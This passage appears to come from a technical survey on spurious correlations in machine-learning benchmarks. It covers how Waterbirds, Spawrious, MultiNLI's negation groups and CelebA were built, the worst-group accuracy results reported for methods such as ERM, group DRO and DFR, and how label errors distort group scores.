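Researchers who control the mix can also vary the strength of the correlation. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 minority pictures from the Waterbirds training set, which made the background a perfect predictor of the label, and kept the usual test set. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after the removal. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) keeps the internal layers of a trained network and retrains the last layer on data in which all groups are the same size.

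| Method | With minority pictures | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |

These 240 pictures are 5% of the training set, and without them every method in the table fails. Group DRO can't increase the weight of a group that has no examples. Roder and Schweighofer's own method avoids the problem by creating new combinations of birds and backgrounds. It trains a small detector on 287 pictures with rough bird outlines, uses it to cut the birds out of their backgrounds, fills the holes and pastes the birds onto other scenes. It reached 92.2% accuracy on the worst group without any minority pictures. This works because the builders of Waterbirds put the spurious attribute in a separable part of the image, whereas gender can't be cut out of a picture of a face.

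### Artefacts and arbitrary percentages

The same experiment shows a weakness of built-in correlations. The designers of Waterbirds chose the 95% figure rather than deriving it from how often people photograph ducks away from water, and raising it to 100% lowers ERM's score by more than 40 points. Sagawa and colleagues released scripts for changing the backgrounds and group sizes, so other researchers can measure scores at many correlation strengths, but most papers report only the score at 95%. CelebA's proportions at least describe a real collection of photographs, although celebrities are an unusual sample of people.

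Pasting also produces unrealistic images. A cut-out bird keeps the lighting and sharpness of its original photograph, and a songbird photographed on a branch may end up in mid-air over the ocean. Sagawa and colleagues pasted every bird, including those on matching backgrounds, so the cut edges appear in all four groups and can't be used to predict the label. The edges could still make the birds harder or easier to recognise than in real photographs.

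Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that their own pasting can put objects in implausible places. In their tests, filling the holes in the backgrounds with a generative model improved worst-group accuracy by only about two points over crude fillings such as the average colour. Masks that included a margin of the old background did little harm, but masks that cut off parts of the bird reduced accuracy sharply. This suggests that rough pasting is good enough for training. The results can't settle the question of realism, because accuracy was measured on the Waterbirds test set, whose pictures are also pasted.

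### Generated pictures

An image generator can draw the animal and its surroundings together, without visible seams. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used one to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six settings (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain). They filled in a template with the breed, location, fur colour, pose and time of day, and gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The generator sometimes left out the dog, so they ran a captioning model on each picture and discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

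Spawrious has two designs. In the *one-to-one* design, each breed has its own background. In the easy version, for example, 97% of the bulldog pictures in one training set and 87% in another show a desert, and the rest show a beach that all breeds share. A training method could use the change from 97% to 87% to recognise that the background is unreliable. In the test, every breed appears on a background that belonged to a different breed in training. A classifier that saw only the background would average about 94% accuracy in training and 0% in the test.

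In the *many-to-many* design, two breeds share two backgrounds. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds are on beaches and in snow, while labradors and corgis are in mountains and deserts. The pairs swap backgrounds in the test. The background only narrows the choice to two breeds, so the background-only classifier would get 50% in training and again 0% in the test. Lynch and colleagues designed this to resemble animal populations that exchange territories between seasons.

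Both tests use combinations of breed and background that don't occur in training, so reweighting the training groups can't reproduce the test set. This means neither test is a group shift in the sense used for Waterbirds. In 2023, a ResNet-50 trained by ERM reached 58.7% accuracy on the hard many-to-many test, and the best of six methods reached 68.9%. All methods scored 98–99% on new pictures with the training combinations.

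Lynch and colleagues could set the difficulty of their dataset only by testing models on it. They chose the easy, medium and hard versions partly by trying random assignments of backgrounds and measuring how well ERM did, and they say they have no theoretical explanation for the differences. The label "hard" therefore described how one set of models had performed, and the ordering has not held up well. When Roder and Schweighofer trained ERM models on the one-to-one versions in 2026, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% on easy, 34.5% on medium and 71.7% on hard.

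Generated pictures also come with less exact information about their contents than pasted ones. In Waterbirds, the mask and the background are known from the start, but Stable Diffusion produces a finished image, and the dataset of these images was released without separate layers for dog and background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how classifiers use visual cues, therefore had to reconstruct the layers. It used a detector and a segmentation model to find each dog, replaced the surroundings with a background from another picture, and ran the detector again to catch any remains of that picture's dog.

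Roder and Schweighofer tested CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with captions, on both synthetic datasets without training it on either. Its worst-group accuracy was 79.9% on the hard many-to-many version of Spawrious and 31.5% on Waterbirds. The 95% rule can't have caused the failures on Waterbirds, because CLIP never trained on those pictures. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in such models' training data and aren't strongly linked to particular backgrounds there, whereas waterbirds appear mostly near water. If so, the correlation in Waterbirds is an exaggeration of one that exists in the world, unlike the correlation in Spawrious, which was invented for the dataset.

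### Natural photographs with a chosen mix

A compromise is to keep real photographs and build the correlation by selecting them. Researchers can do this with MetaShift and NICO++, which sort natural pictures by the context in which an object appears, such as its surroundings or the things next to it. Lynch and colleagues note that MetaShift and NICO, the predecessor of NICO++, don't come with an explicit spurious correlation between context and label. Joshi and colleagues describe NICO as mainly a test of how models perform in contexts absent from their training data. Researchers who want a group benchmark have to decide which contexts to include and how often to pair each one with each label, so although the pictures are natural, the percentages are as artificial as those in Waterbirds.

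*SAGE* reports that ERM has an average accuracy of 77.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.2% on a version of MetaShift. That gap is 13 points, compared with 51 on CelebA in the same table. On MetaShift, DFR raises worst-group accuracy to 72.8% and leaves the average almost unchanged.

Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals, which is close to a natural counterpart of Waterbirds, by selecting photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It has landbirds mostly on land, waterbirds mostly on water, small dogs mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. The larger group of each label is 20 times the size of the smaller one. No bird appears to hang in the air, as one pasted onto a background can, and the test set has 500 pictures of every group, enough to measure accuracy well on the rare ones.

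On SpuCoAnimals, ERM scored 39.0% on its worst group, group DRO 67.1% and the best method 70.1%. These scores are far below those on Waterbirds, but pasting may not explain the whole gap, because SpuCoAnimals also has four labels instead of two and Joshi and colleagues started from a different pretrained network. Selecting photographs instead of pasting also means that backgrounds are not assigned at random. A duck photographed in a park may be standing up and close to the camera, while a duck on a lake is half under water, so the two groups differ in more than their backgrounds.

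### What networks learn from each kind of data

A network can fail on a rare group because it never learned to recognise the bird, or because it recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight. Izmailov and colleagues used DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, to separate these explanations. A network's internal layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer combines them into an answer. If retraining that layer repairs the worst-group score, the features must already have contained the necessary information about the bird.

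On Waterbirds, DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM network from 69% to 91%, slightly above the 90% that a group DRO network reached with DFR. On CelebA, the results with DFR were 89% for ERM and 91% for group DRO. Group DRO's advantage therefore came mostly from how it weighted the features. However, DFR has extra training data in this comparison, because it trains on validation images that other methods use only for tuning, including the 133 images of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

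Izmailov and colleagues then tested how much of the useful information in a network's features came from the Waterbirds training images. They took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, kept its features fixed, and fitted a new last layer to balanced Waterbirds validation data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. For ConvNext Large, which had been trained on a version of ImageNet whose categories include many of the same kinds of birds, the gain was from 94% to 94.3%.

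They concluded that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a method learns features. A high score may reflect a good starting network more than the training that followed. Waterbirds results depend heavily on earlier learning. After DFR, worst-group accuracy was 56% for networks that started from random values and 94% for networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training pictures, the figures were 86% and 88%.

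Training on the target data had a larger effect on the natural datasets. Every network that Izmailov and colleagues tested on CelebA improved, and for many of them a person's gender became harder to read from the features during training. On Waterbirds, the background did not become consistently easier or harder to read. Izmailov and colleagues also tested satellite pictures, grouped by world region, and chest X-rays, where the label is a collapsed lung and the shortcut is the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Neither resembles the photographs in ImageNet, so networks have to learn more of the relevant features from the new data.

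The X-rays were also less tidy than a constructed benchmark. A healthy patient has no reason to have a chest drain, so one of the four expected groups is empty. Retraining the last layer often helped little. A network's ordinary accuracy poorly predicted its worst-group accuracy after retraining, whereas on Waterbirds and CelebA the two rose together almost linearly.

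## How did negation words become a group attribute in MultiNLI?

The correlation in MultiNLI is an unintended side effect of the instructions that the dataset's makers gave to the people who wrote its sentences. It doesn't reflect the outside world in the way that CelebA's hair colours do.

### How the writing task produced the correlation

MultiNLI follows the procedure of an earlier dataset, SNLI, whose premises are captions of photographs. A crowd worker receives a premise and writes three hypotheses: one that is definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that is definitely not true (contradiction). A quick way to write something definitely untrue is to deny part of the premise. For example, one SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the worker contradicted it by writing that she is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

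Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured which words such habits leave behind. For each word and label they computed the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

The fraction is 1 if the word and the label are unrelated, and higher if they occur together more often than expected by chance. Before computing it, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count so that very rare words could not rank highest by chance. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, has a fraction of 3 before this correction and about 1.06 after it.

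In MultiNLI, the strongest markers of contradiction included "no", which occurs in 7.6% of the contradictions, "never" (5.0%) and "nothing" (1.4%). In SNLI, the strongest marker was "nobody", although only 0.1% of the contradictions contain it. Entailments often contain "some" or "various", probably because workers replaced exact details with vaguer ones. Neutral hypotheses often contain "because", since an invented reason is plausible but doesn't follow from the premise. Even the strongest markers are rare, which Gururangan and colleagues took as a sign that workers used many different strategies.

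Some of the habits may come from the instructions. The guidelines for SNLI showed workers a sample entailment containing the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both later turned up as markers of entailment. But the sample contradiction contained no negation (it moved two running dogs onto a couch), so workers probably started using negation on their own. Evidence from Indonesian also suggests that the correlation depends partly on the writers. *IndoNLI* (2021) compares sentences by lay annotators with sentences that experts wrote under a different protocol. The three strongest markers of contradiction in the lay data were all negation words, compared with only one of the top three in the expert data. If the logic of contradiction alone produced the correlation, changing the writers and the protocol should have made little difference.

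The fault lies in the mix of examples, not in any single one. A contradiction containing "never" is still a contradiction. Deleting the suspicious examples doesn't fix the mix. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a marker for those labels instead. Scoring by group keeps all the examples.

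### Six groups and a new split

Sagawa and colleagues used four of the words ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing") to define a binary attribute, which is "negation" if any of the four appears in the hypothesis and "no negation" otherwise. Their example of the common pattern, a contradiction with a negation word, has the premise "The economy could be still better" and the hypothesis "The economy has never been better".

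The standard version of MultiNLI puts about 90% of the examples in the training set, 5% in a public development set and 5% in a test set with hidden labels. Researchers can only score a model on that test set through an online leaderboard, which does not report accuracy by group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the training and development sets, shuffled them, and used 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, to get more precise scores for the rare groups. This leaves a model with only about half its usual training data, so scores on this split are not comparable with ordinary MultiNLI scores.

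The table gives the number of training pairs in each group, as *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) report it. The last column gives the test accuracy of the ERM model that Liu and colleagues trained in 2021.

| Group | Training pairs | Attribute-only accuracy | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 0% | 77.0% |
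| Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 100% | 94.5% |
| Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 100% | 86.1% |
| Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0% | 80.4% |
| Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 0% | 81.8% |
| Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 0% | 67.9% |

At least one of the four words appears in 14,671 of the 206,175 hypotheses (7%). Of these, 76% are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. Negation and contradiction occur together about 2.3 times as often as they would by chance, and this ratio is the fraction inside the PMI formula.

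The attribute-only classifier answers "contradiction" whenever it sees a negation word. For all other hypotheses it answers "entailment", which is more common than "neutral" by just 746 pairs. It is right on 78,534 training pairs, or 38%, while always answering "entailment" would be right on 33%. On Waterbirds, the corresponding classifier reaches 95%. Negation is strong evidence when it is present, but it is absent from 93% of the hypotheses. (A classifier that reads the whole hypothesis without the premise gets about 54% of MultiNLI right, so the four words account for only part of what the hypotheses give away.)

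A model that relies on a rare cue can fail on entire groups and still have high average accuracy. Suppose a model labels every pair correctly, except that it answers "contradiction" whenever one of the four negation words appears. On the training set, it would be wrong on 3,513 pairs, with an average accuracy of 98.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

The real ERM model in the table shows a milder version of the same pattern. When a negation word is present, its accuracy is 17.5 points higher on contradictions, 5.7 points lower on entailments and 13.9 points lower on neutral examples. The model does worst on neutral examples with negation, even though entailments with negation are the smallest group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which uses the same four words and the same split, also reports that neutral examples with negation tend to be the worst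 group for standard models. A plausible reason is that a hypothesis that denies something the premise never mentions is easy to mistake for one that denies the premise.

The model's second-weakest group, contradictions without negation, makes up 28% of the training data, so the usual explanation, that models neglect rare groups, can't explain the weakness. These pairs lack the negation words that make other contradictions easy to classify.

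### What the word list leaves out

In an invented example, the premise is "The train was full" and the hypothesis is "The train had no free seats." The hypothesis follows from the premise and contains "no", so the pair belongs to the smallest group, entailment with negation. A model that relied only on that word would label the pair a contradiction. If the hypothesis were "Not one seat on the train was free", the meaning would be the same, but the pair would move to the group of entailments without negation, because "not" isn't on the list of negation words.

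The list also omits "none", "neither", "without" and contractions such as "didn't". *Mind the GAP* uses a hypothesis in which residents "can't go anywhere else" as an example of a contradiction without negation. Liu and colleagues illustrate negation with a hypothesis that begins "Neither Vrenna nor myself", but the published rule would place it among the examples without negation because it contains none of the four words. Liu and colleagues presumably chose it because a reader would call it a negation.

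Negation in the premise doesn't count either. In another example in *Mind the GAP*, the premise is "that's not too bad" and the hypothesis is "it's better than nothing". The pair belongs to a negation group only because the hypothesis contains "nothing", which doesn't deny anything in this phrase.

A short list was reasonable because its four words came from a published measurement and anyone can apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of sentences without human annotators. An omitted word such as "not" may also be a weaker clue to the label, because people use it in all kinds of sentences. But the attribute is then "contains a word that crowd workers favoured when writing contradictions", which is narrower than negation. If a model learned to treat "n't" as a sign of contradiction, some of its mistakes would fall in the "no negation" groups, where the many other examples would hide them.

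Newer language models seem to represent negation in a way that doesn't match the list. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) studies Phi-4 Mini and Qwen3-8B by copying part of the model's internal state from one example to another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The paper identifies this part using only sentences with "did not", but copying it also works for "didn't", "never" and "failed to", even though "failed to" contains no negation word. If a model uses the same internal state for all these forms, then a rule that separates "never" from "didn't" assigns examples to different groups even though the model processes them in the same way.

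### Scores on the six groups

Sagawa and colleagues obtained these results on MultiNLI in 2019, using the best settings from their search. *Upweighting* gives rare groups larger fixed weights during training.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Upweighting | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO gains 11 points on the worst group, much less than on the two image datasets, and loses 1.4 on average.

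Sagawa and colleagues implemented upweighting by drawing from each group with equal probability, so hypotheses with a negation word make up half of the training examples drawn, instead of 7%. In one pass, meaning as many draws as there are training pairs, each entailment pair with negation is drawn about 23 times, while each one without negation is drawn about once every two passes. They suggest that upweighting fails because it overemphasises the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can avoid this problem because its weights change during training.

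Researchers still use negation in MultiNLI as a test case. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes it among its benchmarks, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* calls it the standard setup. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, gives scores for six groups formed from negation and label, measured on part of the public development set instead of the 2019 test set. ERM reached 62.1% on the worst group with BERT and 71.3% with RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT. The best of seven other methods reached 73.9% with BERT and 77.0% with RoBERTa.

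These scores also show why Sagawa and colleagues wanted a new split. The worst group in *UNMASK* is again neutral examples with negation, and it has only 87 sentence pairs. At an accuracy near 70%, the standard deviation from sampling alone is about 5 points, compared with about 1.4 on the much larger 2019 test set. With RoBERTa, three methods tie at 77.01% because each got 67 of the 87 pairs right on average over three runs. ERM got 62 right, so the three methods improve on it by five pairs.

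### Negation as real evidence

Negation is harder to dismiss as irrelevant than the background of a bird picture. Without "never", the hypothesis about the economy would read "The economy has been better" and no longer contradict the premise, so a reader needs the word to label the pair correctly.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, build this objection into a classification of features. They define two quantities:

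- The *probability of necessity* concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if something else took the feature's place.
- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns examples that have neither the feature nor the label. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

Their example of an irrelevant feature is the director's name in a film review. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves a positive review positive, and adding his name to a negative review doesn't improve it, so the name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency. Negation has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. If a premise says that a sum of money will increase, then "The sum will not grow" is a contradiction, and removing "not" changes the label. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis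 doesn't reliably produce a contradiction, and it may produce an entailment if the hypothesis already contradicts its premise.

Both probabilities are averages over contexts. Joshi, Pan and He give an example with the premise "The woman was happy" and a hypothesis in which the woman angrily remarks that something will not work. The hypothesis contradicts the premise because the woman is angry, so removing the "not" would not change the label.

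They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. By this definition, negation is spurious even though it is necessary. They concede that the definition may be too strict for language, since context can change the effect of almost any word. Still, it distinguishes using an irrelevant word from using a relevant word while ignoring the rest of the sentence.

An artificial task from the same paper shows that a feature can be necessary for finding the answer without being correlated with it. The input is a sequence of symbols, and the answer is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 appears in the sequence, but not both. Suppose the first two symbols match half the time, whether or not there is a 2. Then the presence of a 2 is uncorrelated with the answer, but no model can solve the task while ignoring it. So breaking the correlation between negation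 and contradiction in MultiNLI would not make negation irrelevant.

Removing a negation word often changes the correct answer, so researchers can't require the model's answer to stay the same when this attribute changes, as they can with backgrounds.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it measures whether answers are correct, not whether they stay unchanged. A model can use the word "no" to understand "The train had no free seats" and get credit for a correct answer. The score penalises a model for predicting the label from the word alone. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) describes a model that makes this kind of mistake by predicting a contradiction between "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", although the four-word list would not count "don't" as negation. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022)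 adds that the frequency of negation may differ between datasets and between the settings where people use a model, and that a predictor which relies on negation being rare isn't truly competent. That is a reason to score the groups separately even if all four words are legitimate evidence.

However, because negation works together with other words, examples with and without it may require different skills. An entailed hypothesis with a negation word often involves a double negation or a comparison, which may be difficult for a model for reasons unrelated to any shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He tested another necessary feature, the share of words that a hypothesis has in common with its premise. They trained RoBERTa on examples with high overlap, balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. The model did poorly on examples with low overlap, especially entailments. When they repeated the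 test with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy was about the same with and without the marks. Balanced training data therefore need not lead to equal accuracy across the negation groups, and some of the gap between them may reflect harder sentences.

Removing information about a feature a model needs can make the model less accurate. When Joshi, Pan and He removed information about word overlap from a network's features, its accuracy on the minority group dropped sharply, while removing information about exclamation marks did little harm. The negation scores in *UNMASK* only partly fit this pattern. LEACE, a method for erasing a chosen concept from a network's features, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% with BERT, 27 points below ERM, but matched ERM with RoBERTa. DFR, which erases nothing, did almost as badly with BERT (37.9%), so erasure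 may not have caused the drop.

Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found that negation is underrepresented in these benchmarks, and that a reader can often ignore the few negations they contain and still answer correctly. When they wrote new pairs in which negation plays a critical role, the leading models of 2020 did poorly. A model that ignored "no" and "never" would misread the sentence about the train, but it might still answer many MultiNLI pairs correctly. A high score on all six groups is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't treat the four words as a signal for contradiction, but much weaker evidence that it understands them.

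## How reliable are the labels that define the groups?

In MultiNLI, a program can assign the spurious attribute by searching each hypothesis for four words. CelebA and CivilComments depend on people's judgements for both the attribute and the label, and a mistake in either puts an example in the wrong group. If an annotator tags a blond woman as male, she is counted among the blond men, and the model still gets credit for answering "blond". A dark-haired man mistakenly tagged as blond is counted in the same group, but the model is marked wrong for correctly answering "not blond".

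### An audit of CelebA

CelebA has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. Its makers said only that a professional labelling company had supplied the 40 tags for each photograph, and gave no estimate of how accurate they were. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, checked them in three ways:

1. Two annotators independently assigned all 40 attributes to 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. This measured how well people agree, without using CelebA's own tags.
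2. They collected 5,068 pairs in which the same face image appears twice, for example with different brightness. The two copies should have identical tags.
3. For the 12 attributes on which the annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time, two people examined at least 500 photographs with each value of the tag, settled their differences, and compared the result with CelebA.

The table gives the results of the first two checks for some of the attributes.

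| Attribute | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with different tags (of 5,068) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 |
| Gray hair | 37 | 49 |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 |
| Black hair | 232 | 270 |
| Brown hair | 284 | 376 |
| Oval face | 466 | 535 |

The blond tag differs in 112 pairs of duplicate photographs. Most people in the pairs aren't blond, so the tag is less consistent than it appears from that count. Of the 1,606 photographs in the pairs with the blond tag, 7% have a duplicate without it.

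In the third check, the tag was wrong for 4.2% of the photographs tagged male (21 of 500), compared with 0.18% of those tagged not male (1 of 563). This check excluded blond hair because the two annotators had disagreed about it too often.

If CelebA's annotators had made mistakes independently on each copy at the 4.2% rate, roughly 190 of the duplicate pairs would have different gender tags, but only 12 do. The annotators may have made the same mistake on both copies, or the auditors may have counted some correct tags as wrong. The auditors saw only cropped faces, while the original annotators may have seen the whole picture. Wu and colleagues suggest this may explain errors in the necklace and necktie tags, and it could apply to gender too.

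### Why small error rates matter in rare groups

The 1,387 blond men in the training set are a small group compared with the others. If annotators tagged 1% of the 22,880 blond women as male, they would add 229 women to that group. If they tagged 1% of the blond men as female, they would add only 14 men to the blond women, too few to matter.

The audit's figure could mean much worse contamination. The training set has 68,261 photographs tagged male, and 4.2% of that is 2,867. If all of these show women, and they are blond as often as other women in CelebA (24%), then 694 of them would be among the "blond men", which is half the group. This is only an illustration, and its assumption about hair colour may well be false. If the mislabelled women were blond only as often as men are (2%), they would account for about 58 of the "blond men", or 4% of the group.

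Published scores suggest that fewer than half of the "blond men" in the test set are mislabelled women. The ERM model of Sun and colleagues classified 40.3% of this group correctly. If half the group were women, and the model classified them as accurately as other blond women (at least 86%), it would score at least 43% even if it got every man wrong. This argument fails if the mislabelled women also resemble men in the features the model uses. A direct audit of the group would settle the question, but none appears to have been published.

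Errors in the hair tag could come from an even larger group, the 66,874 non-blond men. If annotators wrongly tagged 1% of them as blond, the blond men would gain 669 photographs. But the predictions of Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model matched the tags on 160 of the 180 blond men in the test set. Since a model can't predict random errors, such errors can't make up much more than a tenth of that group.

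Wrong labels could still account for some of the remaining errors. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examined the mistakes of a CelebA model with 89% worst-group accuracy and found blond people whom the dataset labels as not blond. The check covered only the model's mistakes, so it doesn't give an error rate for the labels. But it suggests that a model scoring near 90% may be losing points for correct answers, which makes small differences between such models even harder to interpret.

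Another CelebA benchmark, with heavy make-up as the label and gender as the attribute, has a much smaller rare group. *Bias Mimicking* (2022) found only nine test images in it. For four of them, the researchers couldn't tell by eye whether the person was wearing heavy make-up, and three of the other five showed the same person. They left the benchmark out of their experiments.

### Songbirds among the waterbirds

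The background labels in Waterbirds should be fairly reliable, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds themselves. The bird labels depend on CUB's species labels and on how Sagawa and colleagues sorted the species.

Van Horn and colleagues found that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong, a figure cited in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020). When Anderson and colleagues trained models on a corrected version, accuracy at naming the species rose by 2–3 points. The effect on Waterbirds should be smaller, because people mostly confuse species that look alike. Mistaking a California gull for a western gull changes the species label but not the label "waterbird". The number of errors that confuse a waterbird with a landbird is unknown.

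Sorting the species introduced a larger error. Jo and colleagues report that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds, and credit the finding to Asgari and colleagues (2022). They don't name the species, but a table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks three songbirds as "water", probably the same three: the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee. A text search likely caused the error, since "tern" is on the list of seabirds and also appears inside "eastern" and "western".

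CUB has about 29 test pictures per species, so the three species would supply about 87 of the 1,284 "waterbirds" in the Waterbirds test set, or 7%. A model that classified every bird correctly would then score about 93% on waterbirds on land.

Jo and colleagues replaced the benchmark's waterfowl with seabirds, which was supposed to make it harder. They noticed the labeling problem when Group DRO scored higher on this version than on the original (91.7% against 90.6%). The change had removed the mislabeled songbirds from the waterbirds on land. With corrected labels, the score on the original rose to 94.1%, so the new version was harder.

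A model can also learn to label songbirds as waterbirds, because the training labels contain the same mistake. The ConvNext Large network of Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy, presumably with the original labels. It therefore misclassified at most 18 of the 642 images labelled as waterbirds on land, although about 43 of those 642 would show songbirds. If so, it labelled more than half of those songbirds as waterbirds, and these predictions were counted as correct.

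### Mistakes and borderline cases

Anyone with a bird guide can correct a meadowlark mislabeled as a waterbird, but two careful people can disagree about whether dark blond hair counts as blond without either being wrong. Even eyeglasses, the attribute with the fewest disagreements in the audit, had three borderline cases, all people wearing their glasses on top of their heads. A written definition would settle such cases, but someone has to choose it, and a different choice would give different groups.

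Blond hair may have fewer borderline cases than other hair colours. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained a classifier on the CelebA tags and looked at how many photographs fell close to its boundary between yes and no. Many did for brown and black hair, but few did for blond hair and "Male". This is evidence that CelebA's annotators applied the blond tag in a way a network can learn. It doesn't show that other people would apply the tag to the same photographs, and the two annotators in the audit disagreed on one photograph in ten.

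The "Male" tag records how an annotator read a face, not how the person describes themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that CelebA uses a binary gender scheme and that its tags reflect the norms of a particular time and context. The audit's 4.2% therefore measures how often two later readers of the photographs disagreed with the labelling company. Comparing tags across photographs of the same person could provide a better check, since CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, found that these tags sometimes conflict. For gender, a conflict probably indicates an error, but for hair colour it may only mean that the person dyed their hair.

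Researchers still use CelebA despite these problems. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes blond hair and gender among its test cases and lists the inaccurate tags as one of the difficulties. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues avoided part of the problem by following the standard practice of removing sentence pairs on which the annotators had reached no consensus. This makes the labels more reliable, but the scores then don't measure performance on sentences that people find ambiguous.

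### Votes on toxicity and identity

In CivilComments, crowd workers judge whether a comment is toxic and which identities it mentions. A cutoff turns their votes into yes-or-no labels. With a cutoff of one half, for example, a comment that six out of ten workers call toxic is labeled toxic. The same kind of rule decides whether the comment mentions women.

The eight identities in the standard scoring are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. An insult aimed at Muslim women belongs to two of the 16 groups, toxic comments that mention Muslims and toxic comments that mention women. If the toxicity votes fell just short of the cutoff, the comment would move to the two matching non-toxic groups. If too few people thought it mentioned religion, it would leave the Muslim group but stay in the female one. A comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs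 to no group.

When raters are closely split, a comment's label depends partly on who happens to rate it. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic. In a random panel of ten, fewer than half would call it toxic about 17% of the time, and the comment would be labeled non-toxic. Deciding what a comment mentions can be just as uncertain. For example, people would disagree about whether a complaint about a church choir mentions Christians.

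This uncertainty affects what the group scores mean. The ERM model of Liu and colleagues was right on 96.3% of the non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 74.6% of those that mention Black people. The model may have treated the mention as a sign of toxicity. But if raters were more divided about comments that mention Black people, more of the "non-toxic" ones would have missed the cutoff by a vote or two, and any model would be less accurate on them. Testers could use the vote counts to help separate the two explanations, for example by scoring only comments on which nearly all raters agreed.

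### Training with wrong group labels

Group labels also guide training, where small error rates do a lot of damage. Suppose someone recorded the wrong background for a random 5% of the Waterbirds training pictures. Each minority group makes up about 5% of its bird type, so about half the pictures listed in each would then be wrong. The pictures listed as landbirds on water would include about 175 that are really on water and about 175 that are really on land. Those listed as waterbirds on land would include about 53 that are really on land and about 53 that are really on water.

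Giving the four listed groups equal weight would no longer remove the correlation. Only about 25% of the reweighted landbirds would be on water, instead of the intended 50%, and the background alone would still predict the label 75% of the time.

*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) tested how annotation errors affect two methods: giving rare groups more weight and discarding examples from common groups. Worst-group accuracy fell in much the same way for both as the errors increased. With 5% of the annotations wrong, a method that ignored the annotations could do better than existing methods that relied on them.

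Wrong class labels cause a different problem for group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) demonstrated this on artificial data with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the labels flipped in one of the large groups. The model was too simple to memorise the flipped labels, so that group's loss stayed high and group DRO trained only on that group, rather than the small group it was meant to help. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) notes that a single example can also have a high loss either because the shortcut fails on it or because its label is wrong.

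Some methods are less sensitive to wrong class labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights each training example by its estimated effect on a separate target set. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers corrupted up to 40% of the labels, because almost all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. The paper therefore recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the target set.

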